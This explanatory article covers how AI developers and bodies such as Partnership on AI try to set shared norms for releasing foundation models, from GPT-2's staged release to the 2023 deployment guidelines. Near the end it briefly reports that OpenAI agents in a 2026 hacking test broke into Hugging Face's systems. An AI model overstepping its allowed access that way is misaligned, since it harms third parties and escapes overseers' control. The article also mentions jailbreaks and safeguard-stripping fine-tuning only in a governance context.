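# How AI developers try to agree on responsible release: Partnership on AI and other joint bodies

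## What a release is, and who tries to set shared rules for it

A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is an AI model that is trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. After training, the developer has to decide who outside the organisation gets access, in what form, and when. Any such access is a release, from a trial with a few dozen testers to files that anyone can download.

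Developers mostly decide for themselves how to release a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, observed that the field had no standards body for release decisions and no default organisation to bring developers together to discuss them. Several organisations have tried to take on these roles. One of the oldest is Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies announced in 2016. These bodies write guidance and collect pledges, but so far none can stop a company from releasing a model.

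### The range of release options

Solaiman sorted the generative AI systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A developer's options after choosing a level depend mostly on whose computers run the model. Solaiman's employer, Hugging Face, paid for the research. It runs a platform on which developers share models, so it has an interest in openness, though the paper describes the drawbacks of openness plainly.

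A fully closed system stays inside the organisation that built it, so strictly speaking it has not been released. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher, and Google its image generator Imagen, without letting outsiders use either. The developer keeps full control of the system and is the only one able to examine it. Outsiders see only the examples the developer publishes, and it may pick ones that make the system look good.

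With hosted access, the model runs on the developer's servers and users reach it through a simple interface, as they do with the image generator Midjourney. The developer can filter requests, log what people do, ban a user or shut the service down. Meta shut down a public demo of Galactica, a language model, within three days of launch, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation.

Access through an application programming interface (API) lets other software send requests to the model, and sometimes lets customers adapt it with their own data. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 this way. Outside researchers learn more through an API than through a chat window, and the developer can still track accounts, limit the number of outputs per user and revoke access. However, outsiders can still infer some details the developer hasn't disclosed. EleutherAI, a research collective, used API test results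 to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models, which OpenAI had not published.

Hosted and API access are both forms of *restricted release* because the developer can limit or withdraw access. The developer can restrict either one further by approving users individually, which Solaiman calls gating. Gating works tolerably well when the model stays on a server, but badly when users can download it, because an approved user can pass the files to someone else and the developer will probably never know.

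An *open-weight release*, which Solaiman calls downloadable access, lets other people download the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, change it and remove its content filters. The developer cannot recall the copies. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, as Stability AI and Runway did with the image generator Stable Diffusion, but to enforce the licence it has to discover violations and pay for lawsuits. A fully open system, such as the language model BLOOM by the BigScience community of over 1,000 researchers, removes any remaining restrictions on access and adds the training data, code and documentation, so that others can study how the model was made and try to rebuild it.

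The remaining level on Solaiman's gradient is *staged release*, in which the developer widens access in steps and uses the time between them to look for harms and test safeguards. The process can end at any of the other levels. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied possible misuse. Stability AI planned something similar for Stable Diffusion in 2022, with a hosted version first and the weights later, but somebody leaked the weights after twelve days. A staged plan therefore depends on the developer's security, since a leak can irreversibly release the weights before the developer intends to.

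After GPT-2, developers generally became less open with their models. By 2022, language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while stronger ones from large companies tended to be closed. Although that pattern was specific to the period, the differences in control between open and closed models persist because they depend on where the weights are.

### Why one developer's choice affects everyone else

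A release often harms people who neither chose it nor paid for it. For example, people shown in fabricated sexual images and voters who read machine-written disinformation never agreed to the terms of service of the systems involved. Specialists disagree about who is responsible for such harm. Solaiman cites a survey of natural language processing researchers in which about half said that developers bear ethical responsibility for what others later do with a public system.

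Withholding a model also harms people outside the company. It concentrates power in the few firms that can afford to train large models, and it keeps independent researchers from finding faults, including biases against groups that have no members working there. Solaiman gives the example of a firm that blocks access from a region at war, which may prevent some disinformation but also shuts out everyone there who had an ordinary use for the system. A rule about release therefore has to weigh the harms of withholding a model against the harms of releasing it.

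One firm's restraint protects the public only until another firm releases something comparable. In 2022, OpenAI kept its image generator DALL·E 2 on its own servers and took seven months to open an API. That same year, the weights of Stable Diffusion were on the open internet, with a safety filter that users could disable. OpenAI had also offered GPT-3 only through an API, and Meta then let researchers download OPT-175B, a model of about the same size. The delay before a rival's release has some value, since researchers can use it to build detection tools or warn likely targets. The basic case for shared rules is that the firm that waits bears all the disadvantages of waiting and cannot extend the delay without its rivals' cooperation.

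### Norms, commitments, standards and laws

"Shared rules" can mean four rather different things.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Release norm | Nobody in particular, or a body that hopes others will adopt its text; it lives in what developers expect of each other | Criticism and a worse reputation |
| Voluntary commitment | The company that makes the pledge, often on a text that a government or industry group has drafted | Embarrassment, and pressure from whoever brokered the pledge |
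| Technical standard | A standards body, through committees of experts | Loss of a certificate or a customer; legal trouble only where a law or contract refers to the standard |
| Law | A legislature, with regulators filling in detail | Fines, orders or court cases |

Companies can adopt a norm even when nobody enforces it. The model card, a short document that describes what a model does and where it fails, spread this way. Solaiman found some documentation of this kind in releases from many companies, including Google, OpenAI and Stability AI. But producing a model card is much easier for a company than postponing a launch, so the success of model cards is little evidence of whether companies would follow a norm of delaying releases.

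Standards first require agreement on what to measure. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who runs Partnership on AI, compared AI policy to regulating roads without agreed speed limits or crash tests. Her model is aviation, where in 1944 governments created a United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, to replace a patchwork of national rules. The comparison is a fair argument for common measurements, but governments backed the aviation agency from the start, and the AI bodies lack that backing. Solaiman made the related point that nobody can enforce responsible release until someone has defined it.

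These categories overlap in practice. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but EU authorities have approved it as a way to meet the requirements of the AI Act, which is law, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Guidance that starts as a norm can also gain authority when an official body cites it. Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports that several US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had cited the organisation's work.

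### Who sits in the room, and who pays

The bodies that write these rules differ most in their membership and their money.

In a multi-stakeholder body, companies draft guidance together with civil society groups, academics and sometimes governments. The main example is Partnership on AI, which is funded by companies and charitable foundations. A developer-run body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, admits only the firms. Several makers of the most capable ("frontier") models founded the Forum in 2023, and its members fund it. Governments can also broker agreements by convening a meeting at which companies sign commitments, as Britain and South Korea did for the AI safety commitments made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Academics can propose norms from outside, as Stanford University researchers did when they called for community norms on the release of foundation models. Universities and their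 funders pay for that work, and developers are free to ignore it.

A forum of developers has members who understand the systems and will have to carry out its decisions, but none of them represents the people a release might hurt. Civil society groups can represent those people, but including them makes agreement slower and vaguer.

### Partnership on AI as an organisation

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016, together with Google's London laboratory DeepMind. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016), written by DeepMind's co-founder, described a forum for open discussion that would also formulate best practices. According to *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016), the five companies would each hold a seat on a ten-member board, people from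 universities and non-profits would fill the rest, and the group did not intend to lobby governments. Parloff thought the companies wanted, at least partly, to calm public fears about AI.

The board took shape in January 2017, when Apple joined. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) lists Dario Amodei among the six other new members. He was then a researcher at OpenAI, which was still a non-profit, and later co-founded Anthropic. His seat is a small example of how unstable the distinction between company and non-profit has been in this field. The distinction matters because the organisation's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*.

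Companies hold half the seats on the board, which approves the overall research strategy and every application for membership. The board does not decide what a given project concludes. The organisation presents this as protection against companies that might dislike a recommendation, and it does protect the conclusions, but not the choice of topics.

Leadership has moved away from the founders. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chaired the board until 2024, and Jerremy Holland of Apple followed him. In 2024 Partnership on AI added six directors, from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation, Microsoft, the bank Capital One and two universities. In 2026 it appointed Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC, as its first chair from outside the technology companies.

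The funding has also changed. The founding companies gave multi-year grants, and each for-profit partner now makes an annual contribution. Primary corporate funding goes to general operations so that a company cannot pay for a particular programme, though it can still decline to contribute the next year. *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, ProPublica's collection of the organisation's tax filings, puts 2024 revenue at about $9.0 million. The organisation reports that 80% of that revenue, or about $7.2 million, came from companies and 14% from philanthropy. For 2025 it reports 53% and 47%. Because these are proportions, the change could reflect new foundation grants, smaller corporate contributions or both. New donors would probably be welcome, since the filings show that spending exceeded revenue in every year from 2019 to 2023 and net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6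 million. Partnership on AI has since received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations that includes the Ford Foundation, whose technology director joined Partnership on AI's board in 2024.

Partnership on AI reported 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024 and more than 150 partners in July 2026. They include newspapers' and broadcasters' associations, human rights groups, banks and UN agencies, but only some of the organisations that release foundation models. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) lists 13 model providers (organisations that train foundation models and make them available to others) whose practices Partnership on AI examined that year. Seven of them appear among the partners in the 2025 annual report: the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alibaba, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Mistral and Stability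 AI are not listed there. Organisations missing from the list may still have contributed to the work. *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, a 2023 statement from Partnership on AI, names Anthropic among the employers of the people on the committee that steered its guidance for foundation models.

This structure gives Partnership on AI no power over a release. Its 2023 guidance, a set of 22 guidelines for model providers, is meant to complement regulation, and a provider that ignores it faces no penalty. The nearest thing to an obligation is a reporting duty for organisations that volunteered to support a separate framework on synthetic media, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered images, sound and video. They had to write up a case of how they applied the framework, and Partnership on AI published 16 such cases in 2024.

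The main dispute about the organisation is whether persuasion alone changes companies. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 after about a year as a member. It wrote that it had not found that the partnership had changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically, and that the role for groups like itself was shrinking. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*, Terah Lyons, then executive director, replied that her staff worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour. One member's experience over a year is limited evidence, and Access Now wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition, which a body that includes the vendors was unlikely to endorse. But outsiders had little means of checking Lyons's answer, since the partnership, VentureBeat noted, rarely disclosed which members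 had contributed to its policy papers.

In July 2026 the organisation announced the Global AI Progress Hub and an annual report to assess the results. Finlay said at the time that the field "does not lack principles" but lacks proof of good practice. The hub will hold organisations' own accounts of their actions, which the public can consult from spring 2027.

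## How Partnership on AI produces its guidance

Partnership on AI has written two main texts about release. In May 2021 it advised researchers and their institutions on publishing AI work that somebody could misuse, and in October 2023 it advised model providers on deploying foundation models. Staff and partners followed much the same process both times. They chose a problem, gathered people to discuss it, drafted a text, asked outsiders for comments and published it. They hoped that developers would adopt it and that revised editions would follow.

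### Who can change the text at each step

Partnership on AI starts by choosing a question. The board approves the overall research strategy, and staff find topics by talking to partners and outside experts. In practice, much of the agenda has followed the news. The 2021 paper grew out of a dispute over one language model, and work on the 2023 guidance began as chatbots were becoming popular. Guidance that starts this way comes after the decision that prompted it, and a risk that no partner raises may never become a project.

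Staff then invite people to working groups, workshops and sometimes dinners. Participants probably have more influence than people who comment later, because they debate the substance before staff have much of a draft to defend. Attending takes time and money, which favours people with large employers. Partnership on AI admitted in *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) that gatherings on AI governance, including its own, cluster in expensive cities and so often remain "prohibitive in practice" for civil society groups and people from the Global South.

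Whoever drafts the guidance combines those discussions into a single document, and so also decides which disagreements stay visible. A strong proposal can be left out at this stage without anyone formally rejecting it. Outsiders can suggest changes during a consultation but cannot insist on them, and they can tell whether the organisation considered their suggestions only if it publishes the comments or explains its revisions.

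After Partnership on AI publishes its guidance, each developer decides whether to follow it. The organization can ask supporters for case studies, look for signs of adoption and encourage governments to cite the work. It can also revise the guidance if it still has the staff and interest.

### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could continue an opening line for several coherent paragraphs, although it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. With the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

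OpenAI feared that people would use the full GPT-2 model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but thought that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

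The small version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the full one had 1.5 billion. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. (It first reported the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) Between releases, it shared the larger versions privately with research partners, and by August it had four. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at uses by extremists, the University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection.

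Many machine-learning researchers disliked the decision. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they suspected it was meant to attract media attention and objected that secrecy made the work harder to replicate and verify. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported a suggestion that OpenAI rename itself "ClosedAI". People who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased that a developer had raised the question of misuse, even if this model was not especially risky.

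About three weeks after the announcement, Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner to discuss whether review before publication could work. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how groups of guests played the review panel of an imaginary company. The groups had to decide what to do with an invented breakthrough and its paper, code, training data and trained model. The inventions included a synthetic video generator and a system that finds flaws in software.

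Guests doubted that a panel could suppress a result permanently, since other laboratories might reach it within months or years. It seemed more realistic to treat a refusal to publish as a delay and to ask what defences people could build in the meantime. Many guests also thought the best time to prevent harm was while a team was still designing the project.

A survey of 20 researchers afterwards found no agreement on whether to review work before publication. One sizeable group thought openness was almost always best, another saw a use for review, and a third preferred sharing within trusted circles. They did agree that everyone should use the same rules if the field restricted openness. Leibowicz and colleagues called the sample unscientific. Still, it showed that researchers wanted common rules but didn't agree on what the rules should require, a difficulty the later guidance never fully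 resolved.

### The replications, and what OpenAI learned about misuse

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a full-size model. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, published one before OpenAI's own final release. They and their colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided.

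The students started from the code of Grover, a similar model built by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They reconstructed the training data from OpenAI's description, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The Grover team, like OpenAI, had held back its largest models. The students therefore got around both developers' precautions with the help of material those developers had published.

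Gokaslan and colleagues argued that if two beginners could rebuild the model, many others could too, and that defenders needed such models to counter machine-written text. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because a $50,000 bill excludes some people and nobody had to pay it once the weights were online. Still, the replication shows that OpenAI could not decide alone how long the delay would last. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that the popularity of chatbots had brought new interest to the students' dataset.

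Some other developers followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI cited the Grover team and Hugging Face, which decided not to release the large version of a conversational model. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". One difficulty was that it often didn't know whom to contact at another organisation about an unreleased model. The Brown team had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 team with technical questions, without success.

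When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no actual cases. Its partners at Middlebury had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Cornell researchers found that people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

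None of this shows whether withholding the model did any good. The delay may have allowed useful preparation, or GPT-2 may have been too erratic for anyone to bother abusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators grew more coherent. It also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Threats are harder to detect once people can download a model, because the developer gets no logs of how they use it.

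### From one dispute to six recommendations

By August 2019 OpenAI and Partnership on AI had begun a joint project on publication norms. They wanted to draw up questions for scientists to ask before publishing and frameworks for making publication decisions.

The software company Salesforce tried out an early version almost at once. In September it released CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than the full GPT-2. *CTRL* (2019) records that experts at Partnership on AI reviewed the work before release, and that the team discussed questions from the organisation's early drafts. The team also considered how people might misuse the model, attached a code of conduct that was not legally binding, and gave an email address for reporting how people used it. It then released every CTRL model it had trained.

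As a result, CTRL, a larger model that Partnership on AI's experts had reviewed, was free to download while OpenAI was still holding back its 1.5-billion-parameter model. When OpenAI released its model, it said that others had published larger models since August and that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case. CTRL fits that description, though OpenAI did not name it.

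The project also consulted the public. In May 2020 Partnership on AI held two meetups with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit. The institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) then made six proposals, including impact statements, extra pages for those statements, a network of peers to consult and a reform of peer review. Versions of these four appear in the project's final paper. This only hints at outside influence, because NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, was already asking authors for impact statements in 2020.

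Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) appeared on 6 May 2021, with two recommendations for each of three audiences.

| Audience | Recommendation | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Disclose more in papers | State the contribution and motive, the likely consequences and the computing power used |
| Individual researchers | Make talk of consequences normal | Hold seminars, and ask colleagues and people in other disciplines |
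| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier | Ask while an idea is forming and the team can still change it |
| Research leaders | Commend people who identify harms | Support them, so that they need not fear for funding or reputation |
| Conferences and journals | Widen peer review | Judge how seriously authors have considered consequences |
| Conferences and journals | Set up a separate risk review | Have experts from several fields consider redaction, staged release or vetted access |

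The last two recommendations separate tasks that are easy to confuse. A peer reviewer would judge whether the authors had thought properly about harm, much as reviewers already judge knowledge of earlier literature. A different panel would decide whether the harm was serious enough to justify withholding anything. Partnership on AI wanted this separation because authors will stop disclosing risks if they expect disclosure to prevent publication. It also asked for effort in proportion to the size of the advance, so a small improvement might need only a sentence citing someone else's analysis. Partnership on AI conceded that this rule could tempt authors to play down their achievements.

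The project took ideas from fields with longer experience of dangerous knowledge. In computer security, a person who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker first and lets it prepare a fix before telling the public. Partnership on AI liked the principle but saw that it works poorly for realistic fake video, which exploits human eyesight, something nobody can patch. A developer could warn the researchers who build detection tools, but somebody would have to verify that the people asking for early access did that work.

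The idea of an advisory board came from biosecurity. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises on legitimate biological research that others could turn into a threat. Partnership on AI encouraged the AI field to consider an equivalent, but noted that the board covers only one country and that its power is uncertain. In one case the board recommended redacting parts of some research, then reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript, so it is unknown whether the scientists would have complied.

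Biological laboratories also work under graded safety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous work, and Partnership on AI suggested that AI research could too. For example, it proposed extra scrutiny for techniques that make an activity vastly easier to scale or allow a machine to impersonate people. Both the board and the levels are in a chapter on further work, not among the six recommendations. Those recommendations include no rule for deciding when to withhold a model.

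### The 2023 deployment guidance

The 2021 paper was mainly about research. Partnership on AI pointed out that the line between publishing a result and launching a product is often unclear in AI, and it called on companies to help develop common rules for deployment. It began working on such rules itself in 2023.

From April 2023, Partnership on AI consulted people from a range of institutions, eleven of which it named (Partnership on AI, 2023). Seven were companies, or parts of companies, in the industry that the guidance addressed, AI development: Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four were the Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alan Turing Institute and The Future Society. Civil society was represented on the steering committee by a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union.

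Partnership on AI published the draft in London on 24 October 2023, eight days before Britain's AI Safety Summit began. Its advice varies with the type of model and the form of release. The timing drew attention to the draft, but it also meant that officials at the summit could read it more than ten weeks before public comments closed on 15 January 2024. The announcement included eight messages of support, all from current or former members of the organisation's board, its steering committee or the working group.

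Partnership on AI promised an updated version of its guidance for spring 2024. *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, its dated list of posts on the subject, has no entry for a new edition, a summary of the comments, or the planned yearly examples of providers applying the guidance. The list stops in November 2024, and the organisation may have published these elsewhere. Members of the public who commented cannot tell from the list whether their comments changed the guidance.

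Staff kept working on the subject. In 2024 they turned to open models and the chain of companies between a model and its users, and in November they published advice for the European Union based on the guidance. According to *Progress Through Partnership*, Partnership on AI's tenth-anniversary timeline, the organisation contributed to the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. For a body without formal powers, this may have been a better use of time than a second edition, though it did not help the people who had commented on the first.

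### Case studies from supporters of another framework

Partnership on AI got more evidence from its framework on synthetic media, which started in 2023 with ten founding supporters and required them to report. Partnership on AI names Adobe, the BBC, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok among the sixteen organisations behind the 2024 case studies. OpenAI builds systems that generate images, Adobe sells tools for editing them, TikTok distributes what its users upload, and the BBC publishes under its own name, with its own reputation to protect. A label on an image therefore poses a different problem for each of them, and their reports are hard to rank. Other companies can learn from a case study how a practice worked, and critics can hold the organisation to a dated statement. But each organisation described its own conduct, so its case study is poor evidence of how it behaves in general.

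For foundation models, the organisation later chose a method that doesn't need volunteers. Its 2026 report on 13 providers is based on two authors' reading of more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub. Providers can't avoid this kind of study by declining to take part, but they can still withhold relevant information.

### Whether the guidance has changed a release

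Access Now resigned in 2020, complaining that membership did not change companies. Both texts on release came later, so the resignation was not a judgment of them. Assessing them fairly requires looking at what developers did with the drafts and the finished guidance.

CTRL is the best-documented case because Salesforce described the review when it released the model. The review changed the material Salesforce published with CTRL, which included a code of conduct, a set of questions for users and a way to report problems, but it did not lead Salesforce to withhold any of the models. The team said it was avoiding self-imposed moratoriums, which it considered ineffective based on historical evidence.

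Partnership on AI's guidance may have influenced how Meta released its language model OPT-175B in 2022. Partnership on AI says that Meta cited its publication norms when it released the model. According to *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), Meta released versions with up to 66 billion parameters openly and made the 175-billion version available on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Partnership on AI had suggested access on request as one option for risky work, and Meta had earlier released some other large models without that condition. But Zhang and colleagues justify the release mainly by the need for more people to study such models, and the citation doesn't show what Meta would have done without the guidance.

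The anniversary timeline also credits the organisation with a change at Google DeepMind, which in 2022 adopted its recommendations on sourcing data enrichment, the human work of preparing data for AI. This change in practice counts against the broadest version of Access Now's complaint, but it has nothing to do with release. No developer in these cases postponed or cancelled a launch because Partnership on AI's guidance called for it.

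Money is one possible explanation. The organisation's rules on its board and corporate funding make it hard for a company to buy particular wording, but the staff presumably know that an annoyed company can stop its funding. In its 2021 paper, Partnership on AI suggested that researchers might declare any corporate edits to their papers. If it published the edits that companies request to its own drafts, outsiders could judge how much influence the companies had.

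The need for consensus probably explains more, and the evidence for it is clearer. During the publication project, Partnership on AI suggested a pool of experts who would advise on difficult releases under confidentiality agreements. Developers who took the advice might earn a certificate. By May 2021 the pool had shrunk to a proposed database of reviewers, listed as further work, and the certificate was not among the six recommendations. The cost of running such a scheme could explain these changes as well as disagreement could. But the organisation reported that people at its meetings "often strongly disagreed" about how to balance openness against possible harm, and a group that cannot settle that question is left with recommendations about disclosure and discussion.

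Partnership on AI regards its breadth as a strength. When the 2023 guidance came out, the organisation's head of AI safety, Madhulika Srikumar, described the guidance as a bridge between different views of risk that allowed for both open and restricted release. Meta's head of AI research, who was also vice-chair of the partnership's board, praised its treatment of open models. The case for breadth has some merit, since rules that only cautious developers accept would not change what the others do. But a text acceptable to companies with opposite release strategies is unlikely to require either kind of company to change its strategy.

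### The Global AI Progress Hub

The Global AI Progress Hub, announced in July 2026, is an attempt to collect the missing evidence. Organisations will enter information about their actions, their progress and the outcomes they produce. The hub will also track actions that follow from international summits and other forums. Partnership on AI (2026) wants it to help people understand how AI affects human connection, well-being, jobs and the economy. Release decisions are not a separate category in the announcement, so it is unclear how much the hub will record about them.

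Partnership on AI will manage the hub, starting with its own partners and admitting others over time. It named two early contributors, the content studio BBC StoryWorks and a project at the think tank New America on AI for middle powers. Neither develops foundation models. A developer with a poor record will have a reason to stay away or to submit only its better work.

The annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, is supposed to correct for this. A working group of people from inside and outside the partnership will guide its method, and partners are helping to pay for the two projects. The same company could therefore supply data, contribute money and help guide the method. That would not necessarily corrupt the report, but it makes it important to check individual entries. Partnership on AI has not said in its announcement who will do this. Public access is due to begin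 in spring 2027, and outsiders will then be able to compare the entries with the developers' actual releases.

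## What a release decision should include

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, published in 2023 for model providers, is Partnership on AI's fullest account of what a developer should do before a release. The first eleven of its 22 guidelines cover the work up to launch. A provider that followed them all would know a great deal about its model and would have published much of it. The provider would still have to decide for itself how much risk is too much, because Partnership on AI set no limit and gave nobody outside the company a veto.

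### How a model gets its list of guidelines

Partnership on AI built a website that produces a list of guidelines from two inputs, the type of model and the type of release.

There are three types of model. A specialised model does one narrow job, such as generating music, with little potential for harm elsewhere. An advanced model produces realistic text, images, sound or video, or works in a field such as biology where mistakes and misuse can do serious harm. Chatbots and voice-cloning tools are advanced models. A frontier model is a general-purpose system well beyond the current state of the art. A provider that can't decide between two types should choose the more capable one.

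There are four types of release. In open access, the public gets at least the model's weights. In restricted access, people use the model through an API or hosted service. In closed development, only staff and a few outside testers use it. A research release demonstrates an idea and would need much more work before anyone could sell it.

That makes twelve combinations. Eleven return a list of guidelines, and the twelfth, open release of a frontier model, returns two short paragraphs of advice. A specialised model in closed development gets five guidelines, while a frontier model behind an API gets all 22. Within each guideline, baseline practices are the suggested minimum and recommended practices go further. The same practice can be recommended for one type of model and baseline for another. Before publishing weights, a provider can test whether users could strip out the safety features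 by training the model further. Partnership on AI recommends this test for specialised models and includes it in the baseline for advanced ones.

The provider should return to the website when it widens access to the model or adds major capabilities. Each time, it classifies its own model, and nobody checks the classification. Some of the criteria are also out of date. One sign of a frontier model is that its provider lets it carry out commands or act directly in the world. That was unusual in 2023, but AI agents now do it routinely, so a literal reader would put many ordinary products in the top category.

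### From the first risk scan to launch

The provider first looks for risks it hasn't met before (guideline 1). Staff run experiments on the model, consider what could happen if somebody built it into an unexpected product, and estimate how likely and how serious each harm would be. They record the risks in a register. Estimates for unfamiliar risks are mostly judgement, and Partnership on AI does not say what a provider should do when a risk looks both likely and serious.

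Under guideline 2, the provider forecasts what the model will be able to do, starts with a smaller version, and tests the model in limited settings before a full release. A written forecast is useful because the provider can later check it against what the model can do. If the model is far more capable than its makers expected, they understand it less well than they thought. But the guideline doesn't set a minimum length for a trial or specify what result should end one.

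Guideline 3 covers theft and tampering. The provider attacks its own systems, checks whether somebody could corrupt the training data, and sets up procedures for fixing any weaknesses before launch. This produces a list of problems and fixes, but the guideline doesn't specify how strong an attacker the provider should be able to keep out, and defences that stop an amateur may not stop a foreign intelligence service.

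Developers often publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, when they launch the model. Under Guideline 4, they should also prepare a "pre-systems card" before research begins, covering the intended approach to training data, the planned tests and the development team. If outsiders can see this card, they could later compare the plan with what the company did and notice, for instance, that it had dropped an awkward test. Partnership on AI describes the card as a disclosure, but the baseline practices mention only submitting it to regulators where the law requires it. The recommended extras are review by independent experts and a "safety case", a written argument that the model is safe enough to develop, though it is unclear who should judge that argument.

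Guideline 5 comes closest to settling who may block a release. It calls for oversight structures, such as an independent safety board or an ethics review, that set rules for release, "including when a model should not be released". A company can meet the guideline with a policy and a committee, whether the committee can stop a launch or only advise a chief executive who wants to go ahead.

Three guidelines deal with testing. In internal evaluation (guideline 6), reviewers from several disciplines test for unfairness, harmful output and foreseeable misuse, and document their methods. In outside evaluation (guideline 7), researchers from other organisations get access to the model, with enough computing power and time to test it properly. In red-teaming (guideline 8), people inside and outside the provider try to make the model misbehave. These tests produce most of the hard evidence in a release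 decision. Under all three guidelines, the provider should address the risks it finds and adapt its plans "accordingly", a vague requirement that could mean anything from cancelling the launch to adding a line to the terms of use.

Outside evaluation is also limited because the company chooses the evaluators, decides how much time is enough, and can release the model over their objections. Partnership on AI acknowledges that robust third-party auditing is still an open problem.

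Under Guideline 9, the provider publishes its test results, the model's limitations and a "key ingredient list", which can include the model's size, its architecture, the computing power used and the approach to training data. Providers of frontier models can withhold information that would be too dangerous to publish. This exception is sensible in principle, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon could help somebody build one. But the provider decides when the exception applies, so the public may learn least about the most capable models.

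Under Guideline 10, the provider should give developers who build products on the model documentation of its proper uses, its limits and ways to reduce risks. The provider can use this documentation to show that it gave a warning, but not that anybody read it. The documentation also doesn't settle who is responsible if a developer ignores the warning.

The last step before launch is to put safeguards in place (guideline 11). For a frontier model behind an API, these include verifying users' identities, limiting how many requests they can send, filtering content and testing repeatedly against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The tests show how often the safeguards fail, but the guideline doesn't set a maximum failure rate for release.

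Partnership on AI had some reason to leave these gaps. It described the guidelines as a framework for further work, "not intended as a comprehensive set of instructions", and in 2023 few people agreed on how to measure dangerous capabilities. A precise threshold based on a bad test could have been worse than no threshold. But the gaps all favour the company, because the people who want to launch also decide what ambiguous evidence means.

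### Three lists compared

The differences between the lists show where Partnership on AI thought the danger was.

| | Frontier, restricted | Frontier, closed | Advanced, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total guidelines | 22 | 8 | 19 |
| From guidelines 1 to 11 | 11 | 6 | 9 |
| Missing from guidelines 1 to 11 | None | Pre-systems card, outside evaluation, public reporting, documentation, safeguards | Limited trials, pre-systems card |
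| Missing from guidelines 12 to 22 | None | All except fair sourcing of labour and environmental impact | Severe risks to the labour market |

Most of the cuts for closed development follow from having no outside users. For example, a company doesn't need to write documentation for developers who can't use the model. But the list also omits monitoring and incident reporting, which is reasonable only if a model does little harm while it stays inside the company.

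Events in July 2026 undermined that assumption. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to Fortune (2026), one of the models involved was unreleased, and OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week later. The closed-development list has no guideline on watching for such an event or reporting it.

The list on the website also seems to contain a mistake. The text under the heading about security is the text for the pre-systems card, so a frontier developer would find no advice there on protecting its weights. In November 2024, Partnership on AI restored the correct text in a separate checklist for closed development, but that checklist gives the definition of restricted release where the definition of closed development should be.

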